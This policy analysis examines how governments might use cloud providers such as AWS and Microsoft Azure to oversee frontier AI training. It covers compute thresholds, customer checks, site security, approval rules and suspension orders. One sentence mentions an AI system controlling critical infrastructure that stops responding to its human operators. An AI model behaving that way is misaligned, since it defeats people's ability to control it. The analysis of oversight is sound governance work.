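The strongest objection to this argument is that the stock of AI chips grows so quickly that old ones soon hardly matter. If total capacity doubles every year, today's chips will provide only a quarter of it in two years. A government could therefore exempt existing chips and still cover most computing power almost as soon as it would with a retrofit programme. The table shows how much this depends on the growth rate, assuming that all chips stay in use.

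| Growth in capacity each year | Today's chips as a share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 3-fold (about the rate in 2025) | 33% | 11% | 4% |

At recent rates, the reply is even stronger than the way it is usually put. It works well for any requirement that a manufacturer or operator can meet immediately, such as location software on every new chip. It also works for rules aimed at the most advanced models, because developers tend to train those on their newest clusters.

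The calculation changes when a requirement takes time to develop. If chip makers needed 18 months to design a meter and capacity doubled every year, the world would have 2.8 times today's capacity before the first metered chip was ready, all of it unmetered. If they needed four years, it would have 16 times as much. In either case, even if every new chip were metered from then on, unmetered chips would still make up a quarter of the total two years later. The faster capacity grows, therefore, the more a government gains by having a requirement ready early.

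Old chips also still exist after their share of the world's computing power falls. The chips sold by the end of 2025 are enough in principle for about 500 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. A regulator that wanted to make sure nobody could carry out such a run unobserved would still be far from its goal if it covered three-quarters of the world's computing power.

Owners are also in no hurry to scrap existing chips. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and still rents for $2.74 an hour, and EconoTimes reports that its price rose in the last week of November 2026. Large cloud companies generally expect servers to last five or six years. Exempting existing chips from new requirements might lead owners to keep them longer. American air-pollution law set strict standards for new power stations but exempted existing ones until their owners made major changes, which gave the owners a reason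 to keep old plants running. Similarly, if customers disliked a requirement that applied only to new AI chips, the exempt older ones would become more valuable.

Operators replace chips more often than buildings. During one of Anthropic's 20-year data-centre arrangements, an operator could install four sets of chips that last five years each. The operator could put in new cables and switches during each replacement, while the racks are empty, so a government could reduce the cost of requiring separate networks by tying the deadline to the next refit. This would save much less on requirements for walls or a building's position on its site. Operators also can't easily move a grid connection or on-site generators along with the machines, so a rule that made a location unusable would waste them.

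New construction also reduces old buildings' share of capacity, but with a delay. If companies settle the design of a data centre 18 months before it opens, and capacity doubles every year, buildings that are already standing or designed will hold about 71% of capacity in two years and a quarter in three and a half years. A rule could apply to sites under construction, but some of the savings from acting early would already be gone.

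Contracts may outlast several generations of chips. A chip that Amazon installs in 2031 may serve Anthropic on terms the two companies agreed in 2026. If a regulator waited for the hardware to be replaced before adding a requirement, the same contract would still apply, and its change-of-law clause, if it had one, would determine who paid to comply.

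## Can cloud providers be trusted to police their customers?

Cloud providers would have to apply a safety rule to their own customers, even if the rule were well timed and a contract settled who pays for it. Amazon would have to apply it to Anthropic, and Microsoft to OpenAI. Each company owns part of the developer it would check, makes money from that developer's models and sells rival models of its own.

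### Investor, reseller and rival

Amazon would lose both share value and fees if a regulator held up a new Claude model. It held 14.6% of Anthropic when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a 2% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $3.2 billion. Many businesses also buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

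Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI. An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributes around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked providers and developers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. Even without any agreement between them, a provider could accept a partner's description of its work without comparing it with the billing records, or decide every doubtful case in the partner's favour.

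A provider might also be too strict with a customer that competes with it. Amazon sells its own Nova models, and *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft was moving some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. The FTC staff who studied these partnerships raised the possibility of a cloud company limiting computing for its partners and for other developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". A safety duty would make this easier to justify, because a provider could hold back a competitor's chips for a month and say it was completing safety checks.

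There is little evidence of how often either happens. The FTC staff acknowledged that their study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis, and Ferguson (2025), in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, objected to drawing much from such a quick study. The closest example of harsh treatment involves access to AI models rather than computing power. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

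A cloud provider seems more likely to be lenient with large partners, because it has so much money at stake in them. A smaller developer in which the provider owns no shares has more reason to fear strict treatment.

### Amazon and Parler

No cloud provider is known to have cut off a large AI developer over safety, but Amazon and Microsoft have cut off other customers for breaking their terms.

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. From November 2020, AWS sent Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night. In its letter, AWS mentioned 98 such posts and said that Parler had no effective process for removing them. AWS didn't need to inspect Parler's servers to find the posts, because they were on a public website.

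Parler had no one outside AWS to appeal to before the suspension. It sued on 11 January, when its site was already down, and argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Ten days later a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, since the contract also let AWS immediately suspend a customer in breach. The judge described as "dwindlingly slight" Parler's evidence for its claim that AWS was conspiring to help Twitter, a Parler competitor and a bigger Amazon customer. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

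AWS wrote the rule, judged whether Parler had broken it and carried out the penalty. Reasonable people could disagree about what meets the standard of "an effective process", though AWS may well have been right about the posts on Parler.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

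Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had examined its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, but not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

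Microsoft did not announce any way for the ministry to appeal. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report.

In both cases the provider acted under intense public attention, and its technical tools played almost no part. Microsoft could use its records to confirm an accusation once journalists had told it what to look for, but an earlier review hadn't found the problem. A regulator who relied on cloud providers to notice misuse might wait a long time. Providers' records would be more useful for checking suspicions raised by others, such as whistleblowers.

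### Taking decisions away from the provider

Heim and colleagues propose formal rules for when a developer may use large-scale computing. Such rules would prevent most favouritism if they depended on something the provider could count or look up. A rule against renting more than 38,000 H100s to an unregistered developer would leave a provider little room for interpretation, whereas a rule against serving developers with inadequate safety plans would leave it as much as AWS had with Parler. Fixed criteria would still not stop a provider from giving its partner a better price or earlier delivery, which is a matter for competition law.

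An outside auditor could compare the provider's reports with its invoices. This should be a good check because the same invoices determine the provider's revenue and the developer's costs, so hiding a large training run would usually mean falsifying two companies' accounts. It would work less well at Google, which doesn't have to bill an outside customer when it trains Gemini. An annual audit might also come too late, since a 90-day run could finish and the model could go on sale before the auditor arrived. Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and failed to expose Enron's fraud. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor, even if the provider pays.

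Alternatively, the provider could report the facts and leave the decision to a regulator. That would take the decision away from a company that stands to gain or lose billions by it. It would also be slower. AWS gave Parler little more than a day, while a regulator that held a proper hearing might need weeks, so the law would have to say whether a provider could pause a job in the meantime. Officials can also favour or punish companies for political reasons, which is why Heim and colleagues include an appeals process. The main weakness is that the regulator would know only what the provider passed on, so a provider could still protect its partner by failing to notice problems.

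Heim and colleagues also suggest breaking some of the ties through independence rules for providers or limits on partnerships under competition law. Making Amazon sell its Anthropic shares would remove a large conflict of interest, but Amazon would still have the cloud contract, the resale fees and the Nova models. A rule about voting control would not apply to Amazon, because its Anthropic shares carry no votes.

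Fixed numerical criteria and a decision by a regulator would together address most of the risk of unfair refusals, but neither would make a provider closely examine a customer it doesn't want to offend. Governments have mostly relied on penalties to compel that kind of scrutiny, and their experience with banks shows how much difference penalties make.

### What happened when banks had to check customers

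American banks have had reporting duties since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, but for years many did not comply. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985. After the Bank of Boston then received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose, as customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports banks had to file on cash transactions above $10,000. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

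In the 2023 fiscal year, US financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports, or more than 12,000 a day, and nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions. A bank can be fined for missing a suspicious customer but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent one, so it has good reason to file when in doubt.

In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than 72% of the relevant staff at six law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But most individual reports don't seem to help an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found in 2018 that a median of 4% of its members' suspicious-activity reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates their value, because investigators can search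 the database of reports without contacting the bank.

Evidence that the system prevents crime is much weaker. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the money criminals laundered. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, concluded in 2020 that the rules intercepted less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost businesses more than 100 times the sum recovered. These estimates leave out any crimes the rules deterred, which nobody has managed to count.

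Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that complying with financial-crime rules cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Small banks spend more relative to their size. The GAO examined 11 banks and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the four smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

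Policing by banks has also hurt lawful customers. The GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banking, such as delayed transfers. A charity that sends money to Syria earns its bank very little and could cost it a large fine, so the bank may prefer to drop the charity. Banks are also not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them, which makes mistakes hard to correct.

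### Which lessons apply to a few very large customers?

Cloud providers need not flood regulators with reports as banks have. The technology newsletter Interconnected contrasted more than 4,000 American banks with "only a handful of clouds" that matter for AI, and Egan and Heim expected their threshold to affect few customers at few providers. A rule requiring providers to report every rental above a certain size would therefore produce few reports. But if a provider had to report every "suspicious" training run and faced a fine for missing one, it would have the same reason as a bank to report almost everything.

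The cost should also be modest for a company that signs contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, but smaller providers might find it harder to meet. Interconnected warned that such duties would help the biggest clouds get bigger, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. The GAO's figures for small banks support this concern. A high threshold would exempt most small providers, but not one trying to win its first frontier customer.

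Banks drop customers who bring in little money. That hardly describes Anthropic, but it might describe a new developer approaching the threshold for the first time. A provider that had to investigate the developer's owners, and didn't expect much more business from the developer, could find it easier to refuse service. The developer would need to be told the reason and have somewhere to appeal.

A provider may keep quiet about its largest customers, as JPMorgan did with Bernard Madoff. The bank held the main account of his fraudulent investment business for more than 20 years. In autumn 2008 it told the British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true, and withdrew most of its own money from funds that invested with him. Although its duty to report was clear and some of its staff had noticed the problem, it made no such report to the American officials who could have acted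 on it before his arrest that December. In 2014 it agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges.

Penalties for cloud providers would therefore have to be large. The Bank of Boston's $500,000 fine changed the banking industry's behaviour in 1985, but a fine of that size would barely affect Amazon.

Structuring would probably occur in cloud computing too, since a developer could divide a training run among several providers to keep each share below the threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the computing used to train current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would need more than ten providers. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to use about half that number. However, a developer could hide a run only slightly over the threshold by splitting it between two providers.

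### Customers' secrets

A developer might accept that a regulator should know about its largest training runs but not want Amazon or Microsoft to learn more than they already know. The FTC staff found that cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers could give them access to models, development methods, plans for new chips, and customer and revenue figures. One cloud company described the shared information as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

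Egan and Heim reply that a provider can use its billing records to apply a threshold, without seeing any code or data. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to the few companies able to train frontier models and to high-level records of use. The provider might tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

This answer is good for ordinary customers, whose records would stay where they are, but less complete for frontier developers. A rival that knew how many chips Anthropic was using, and when it started, could make a fair guess at the size and timing of the next Claude. The provider already has these records, but a new duty would give it reasons to analyse them more closely and keep them longer. Its compliance staff would have to be separate from the people who build and sell its own models. It is unclear how far the companies already separate them.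 FTC staff listed how information moves between the cloud, investment and AI teams as a question for future study.

The reply also covers only duties that providers can meet with records of use. If a government wanted providers to look for dangerous uses of a model, the providers would have to examine at least samples of content. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several weak signals, so that a provider would inspect selected logs only if a classifier flagged dangerous content and the customer's computing use also jumped. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable for customers who rent their own machines, and note that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth.

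### Would foreign customers still trust American clouds?

Foreign customers might worry that an American provider would pass their information to the US government, and that the government could order the provider to cut them off. Allison and Triolo compare the American plans for customer checks with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US authorities obtain data that American companies store abroad. The act caused a political backlash in France. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval.

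The fear of being cut off has some basis too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara had paid for its licences, and India had not adopted the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Promises of neutrality may not reassure these customers much. Heim and colleagues recall that Microsoft proposed in 2017 that technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks. Five years later, Microsoft took a side by helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia, though many of its customers presumably approved.

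A high threshold would limit the damage to trust. A German hospital or a Japanese bank would never rent enough chips to reach it, so their providers would have nothing new to report. Allison and Triolo propose that the few foreign developers above it report to their own governments. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers also report to the customer's government in allied countries. Either arrangement would ease the worry about information.

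A threshold does much less to address the power to cut a customer off, because that power would be aimed at the few developers above it. A French company training a frontier model on Azure could still lose access because of a decision in Washington. It would also have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere, since five American companies own most of them. The United States could agree to suspend an allied country's developer only with that country's consent. This would address the problem more directly, but it would also let the ally block a suspension that American officials considered urgent.

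## What are the policy options for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure?

Microsoft has asked for stricter regulation of frontier training than any US government has imposed. It has also joined Amazon in opposing identity checks on ordinary cloud customers. Neither company's published policies set a safety condition for customers that rent machines to train their own models.

### What the companies have proposed and opposed

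Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed two kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train or deploy a highly capable model. They would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities and have outside experts test it before release. Operators of AI data centres would need the second, and would have to meet standards for computer and physical security. Developers could run highly capable models only in licensed data centres, though they could get a licence for their own.

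Microsoft called its version of customer checks "KY3C". It would require developers to know their cloud, companies to know their customers in sensitive cases, and AI-generated content to be labelled for the public. Microsoft also suggested that data-centre operators report computing use that looked like a large training run. In October 2023, it supported a coordinated global licensing regime, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

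Microsoft has been much less keen on checking every customer's identity. *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (Inside Cybersecurity) reports that Microsoft and Google asked the Commerce Department to walk back the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order because they already had measures against abuse. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from its 2024 proposal.

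Amazon opposed the checks more openly. In 2023 it helped lead a report to the president criticising them, according to The Record. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that AWS said the next year, in response to the Commerce Department's proposal, that it might drive customers to foreign clouds or to their own, less secure machines. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google, called the checks "overly burdensome" and criticised Microsoft in the same comments, The Record reported.

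These objections were all to checking every foreign customer, most of whom rent very little computing, so they are poor evidence of how either company would react to a rule covering a dozen customers. AWS's warning that customers would leave also applies less to frontier developers, who would struggle to find enough chips at a foreign cloud.

### Do their own policies bind a customer?

Both companies have frameworks for managing severe AI risks, but these cover their own models. Amazon tests whether the frontier models it develops can help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, help a moderately skilled hacker find and exploit valuable new security flaws, or fully automate the development of dangerous AI. It promises not to deploy a model that has any of these abilities without adequate safeguards. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work on responsible AI at Amazon, applied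 the framework to Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon makes no such promise about Claude, which Anthropic trains partly on Amazon's machines.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) extends slightly further, to other companies' models that Microsoft substantially retrains. Microsoft assesses such a model if the retraining used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 operations. The rule does not cover an Azure customer that retrains the same model.

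Customers must follow the provider's terms of use. AWS's Acceptable Use Policy (AWS, 2021) forbids illegal activity, hacking, incitement to violence and spam, but has no rule on training large models. A separate responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025) covers users of AWS's AI and machine-learning services. It bans, for example, deliberate disinformation and weapons that kill without human control, and requires customers to explain their intended uses if AWS asks. This policy might cover a customer that trains a model with AWS's managed machine-learning tools, but probably not one that rents bare machines and runs its own software.

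Microsoft also forbids unlawful use. Its AI code of conduct applies only to its own AI services. Its most direct restriction on training protects its own business by barring customers, with some exceptions, from using its generative AI to produce training data for a model that functions much like a Microsoft service.

A customer that obeys the law can train a frontier model on Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure without showing anyone a safety test, unless its contract requires one. The largest contracts are mostly secret, so they could include such a requirement.

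### Conditions in the providers' own contracts

The lightest option would be for AWS and Microsoft to add a safety condition to their contracts themselves. A customer renting a very large cluster might have to publish a safety framework and have an outside firm test its models. The provider would enforce this by asking for the documents and, if necessary, suspending the account. It could confirm that a test report existed and who had signed it, but not that the test was any good. The cost would be mostly lawyers' time at both old and new sites.

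Amazon and Microsoft both forbid unlawful use of their clouds, so a safety law for developers can become a condition of service without new contract terms, depending on how legislators word it. A developer that fails to publish a document California requires may still be training its model lawfully. But the FRONTIER Act would make it unlawful for an unregistered large developer to train a frontier model, so doing this on AWS would break AWS's policy. AWS could then cut the developer off, but would not have to.

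AWS could add a safety condition faster than Microsoft could, because AWS can change its policy by posting a new version on its website, while Microsoft promises to keep a subscription's terms the same until the customer renews. Neither arrangement would help much in adding conditions for Anthropic or OpenAI, which negotiate their own long contracts.

If AWS and Microsoft adopted the same condition, developers couldn't play one off against the other, but agreeing on which customers to refuse might break antitrust law. Neither company appears to have proposed this option, and developers would presumably resist letting a competitor judge their paperwork.

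### Customer checks and records above a threshold

Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for customer checks in 2023. The Commerce Department would first set a threshold for the number of computing operations, at about the level used to train the leading models of the day, and would review it regularly.

Each provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total. It would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. Most checks would happen before these warnings, because anyone who wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or above it from the start.

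Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors and senior managers. The customer would also have to identify everyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. The provider would check the answers against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. A customer that reached the threshold without completing these checks would lose access.

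The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it was running a finished model but seemed to be training one. It would keep records of the compute it had supplied or refused, and tell the government about any customer that matched an official high-risk profile. Suggested warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than current leading models need. The last sign would need to be applied carefully, because it describes almost every developer about to train the next leading model.

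A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and penalise providers that ignored it. The unit could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Because officials would know less than the companies they regulated, Egan and Heim suggested spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

The scheme can verify who a customer is and roughly how much it has computed, but the running total can overstate the size of the customer's largest training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer whose total reached 10^26 operations might therefore have used only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 of them in its largest run.

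When the warnings come also depends on what the provider counts. A run of 10^26 operations on 17,000 B200s lasts 90 days at 34% utilisation. If the provider measures the operations, the 50% warning comes on day 45, but if it has only billing records and assumes the chips run at full speed, the warning comes on day 15.

Providers would compare customer lists to catch developers that divide their work among several clouds. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish antitrust guidance first.

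Microsoft supported checks of this general kind in 2023. CSET (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department set a compute threshold for large models, adjust it over time and align its requirements with those of allies. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected that the broader 2024 proposal would require providers to log foreign customers' internet addresses with what the law calls a pen register, which is illegal without a court order. Congress could address this in the same law that let providers report large training runs.

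The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw more promise in an alternative in the department's proposal that would have exempted providers from the identity checks if they had good programmes for deterring abuse. That approach suits hacking, because a provider can look for signs of an attack. It would do less to reveal who was training a frontier model, because an ordinary training run doesn't look like abuse.

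The checks would cost about the same at existing and new sites.

### Security standards for training sites

A security standard would specify how well a site must protect a model against theft before anyone can use the site for frontier training. A regulator, or inspectors it approved, would certify each site.

Some requirements could start from what the companies already do. Amazon says AWS admits only screened staff to its data centres, films and logs their visits, and keeps the records for at least ten years. The people who run the buildings can't log in to the software on the machines. An inspector could verify most of this in a visit. For its own high-risk models, Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and against dishonest insiders. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network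 that holds the weights.

Limiting connection speed can make it much harder to steal a model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in under three minutes at 100 gigabits a second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits a second. The same limit would hinder a developer that trains one model across several sites, because those sites have to exchange data quickly.

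Certifying a data center also doesn't cover the customer's own security. A well-guarded site won't prevent theft if the developer's employees can download the weights to a laptop, so the standard would have to cover the developer's access controls too. Such a standard would protect the model from theft but would not show that the model was safe to release.

Microsoft included security in its 2023 licensing plan. In comments on a UK bill, it broadly supported a framework for designating critical suppliers but objected to overlapping supervision of the same data centres. Smaller cloud providers might oppose a strict standard more strongly, given the faults that Nanos and colleagues found in their systems. This option also has the largest cost gap between old and new sites.

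### No large training run without notice or approval

A stronger rule would bar AWS and Microsoft from supplying enough chips for a run above the threshold until the customer proved that it had notified a regulator or received the regulator's approval. The provider would look up a registration or approval number, and the regulator would penalise any provider that skipped this step.

A regulator that only receives notices needs little more than a database and some staff to read what comes in. If it has to approve training runs in advance, it must judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It can examine the developer's security, testing plans and record with earlier models, but it can't test what the new model will be able to do. Microsoft proposed reviews as the work progressed, or "multiple checkpoints along the way". A regulator could also approve a developer for a year at a time instead of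 deciding on every run.

Industry support for requiring approval seems to have weakened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for licensing in May 2023, and Microsoft endorsed the idea that month. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. Heim and colleagues propose requiring only notice, which would be much less demanding for both sides.

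Neither version requires construction. The main drawback of approval is delay. If 17,000 B200s stood idle for 30 days, the lost rent would be about $117 million at the late-November price of $9.52 per chip per hour. That is close to the worst case, because a developer could apply before its rental began or use the chips for smaller jobs while it waited. The law would need to set a deadline for the regulator and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. An understaffed regulator would let everything through if silence counted as approval, and could halt frontier training if silence counted as refusal.

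### Suspension on a regulator's order

The heaviest option is a duty to cut off a customer when a regulator orders it. The regulator would have to establish the facts, and the provider would only verify that the order was genuine and work out which machines it covered.

To carry out the regulator's order, the provider should block outgoing traffic before it stops the chips or warns the customer. A customer that is warned earlier can copy its latest checkpoint to another cloud. Blocking traffic first keeps the newest weights on storage that the provider controls, and the customer can resume with little lost work if the regulator lifts the order. The regulator would also have to send the order to the customer's other suppliers.

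Microsoft's terms already forbid customers from using a service in a way prohibited by a "governmental order or decree". Microsoft normally gives reasonable notice before suspending a service, but can do so immediately if it believes it must. An order against a customer would therefore probably give Microsoft a contractual right to suspend that customer's service, while a statutory duty would require it to do so.

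Egan and Heim support such a power, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a similar one over developers. Microsoft's 2023 plan was narrower. Under it, data-centre operators would be able to intervene when an AI system controlling critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, stopped responding to its human operators. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have endorsed a general power to stop a customer's training.

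Amazon and Microsoft can already disconnect machines, so the technical cost of doing so would be small at any site. Leaving the machines idle would cost far more, because a first emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last up to 45 days. Over that time, a provider would lose about $175 million in rent on 17,000 B200 chips.

### Ways to impose the rules

Congress could impose any of these duties by statute, including when Amazon and Microsoft train their own models. Other policy options work only where the companies want something from the government.

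One of these is government purchasing. Microsoft itself recommended an executive order requiring vendors of critical AI systems to attest that they followed the government's AI risk framework. US agencies already use a security review called FedRAMP for the cloud services they buy, so a president could add security standards fairly easily. A condition about a provider's private customers would be harder to defend. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that procurement law probably didn't let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19.

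The government is also a smaller customer than it may seem. The Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract is worth up to $9 billion over several years, shared among AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year.

Permits and power connections give states and cities some influence over new data centres. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. An electricity regulator can judge a condition like that, but a county planning office can't judge a safety plan for an AI model.

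The federal government can attach broader conditions to leases of its own land. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centres, with requirements for security and for evaluating the national-security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July. Such conditions don't apply to existing sites, and a company that dislikes them can often build somewhere else.

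The European Union supervises large cloud providers directly because banks depend on them. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and that November the EU's financial regulators designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud. The regulators can demand information, inspect sites and recommend changes.

The regulators can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for as long as six months. For a supplier with yearly turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. They can't fine a supplier merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier.

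An AI regulator could use the same model to inspect how AWS and Microsoft check their largest customers, instead of relying on reports on individual training runs. But the European law is meant to keep services running. If banks used a developer's models, a financial supervisor might want to keep those models online when a safety regulator wanted to shut down the developer's machines.

### When should each rule take effect?

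A rule that applied only to new sites would suit requirements for walls, shielded rooms and other parts of a building that are hard to change. Owners would have a reason to start building before the rule took effect, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a site counts as new based on the date its owner gets a permit, lays the foundations or turns on the power. Existing buildings would stay exempt for as long as they operated.

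It makes sense to require separate networks and on-chip features when an operator replaces its chips, but the government would need to set a final deadline in case operators delay replacing them.

Applying safety requirements only when contracts come up for renewal would respect existing agreements, but it would leave Anthropic's main contracts untouched until at least 2033. Other developers could delay the requirements by signing long contracts as soon as they heard that a rule was coming.

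A fixed date for everyone is simpler and treats competitors equally. It suits customer checks, records, register searches and suspension orders, which require no construction. For building work, a single date could make operators compete for the same contractors and shut down many machines at once.

A government could avoid some of the cost of retrofitting by applying the security standard to large training runs. From a fixed date, nobody could begin a run above 10^26 operations at an uncertified site. The owner of an older building could either upgrade it or use it for smaller jobs. Since developers tend to train their largest models on their newest clusters, few old buildings would need upgrading. The rule would also have to cover sites that later ran the finished model, because a thief could steal the weights there too.

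### One training run under each option

| Option | Who enforces it | What the provider can confirm | Extra cost at an existing site | Suitable start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | The provider | That documents exist | Very little | Next contract |
| Customer checks and records | Commerce Department | Identity, owners, approximate compute | Very little | Fixed date for all |
| Site security | Regulator or approved inspectors | Its own protections, some of the customer's | Potentially high | Fixed date for new frontier runs |
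| Notice or approval before training | Regulator, through the provider | That the regulator has a notice or gave approval | No building work, possible delay | Fixed date for all |
| Suspension orders | Regulator, through the provider | That the order is genuine | Idle machines | Fixed date for all |

Suppose an American company that has never trained a frontier model wants to rent 17,000 B200 chips for 90 days, enough for 10^26 operations. This would cost about $350 million at late-November prices, or less if the company negotiated a discount. AWS's self-service system only accepts orders of up to 2,048 chips, so the order would go to a sales team. Neither AWS nor Microsoft would currently have to ask the company about safety.

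AWS could require a safety framework and an outside test of the company's models as a condition of the contract. The company has no earlier frontier model to test, so AWS would have to decide whether a plan is enough. If AWS refuses, the company can try Azure.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, both providers would identify the company before signing, because the order is above the threshold. If an investment fund owned 30% of the company and wouldn't say where its money came from, the provider might have to report the company to the Commerce Department.

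A security standard would limit where the job could run. If Microsoft had 17,000 free B200s only at an uncertified site, the customer would have to wait, go to AWS or pay for an upgrade. A notification rule would delay the job by a few minutes while the provider checked the register. If the rule required approval, a sensible customer would apply months before it needed the chips.

If a regulator orders a halt to the run at AWS on day 60, AWS blocks outgoing traffic and then shuts down the chips. By then the run has completed about two-thirds of its operations, and the company training the model may already have copied an earlier checkpoint elsewhere. The regulator therefore has to order the company not to continue the run on Azure, and tell Microsoft about that order.

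The company could also have split the run equally between AWS and Azure from the start. If both providers measured the operations, each would count about 5 × 10^25 and get its 50% warning around the time the run finished. If they used billing records and assumed full speed, each would count nearly 1.5 × 10^26 and see the company cross the threshold on about day 61. The cruder billing method would detect this run, but it would narrowly miss the same run split equally among three providers, unless those providers compared their customers.
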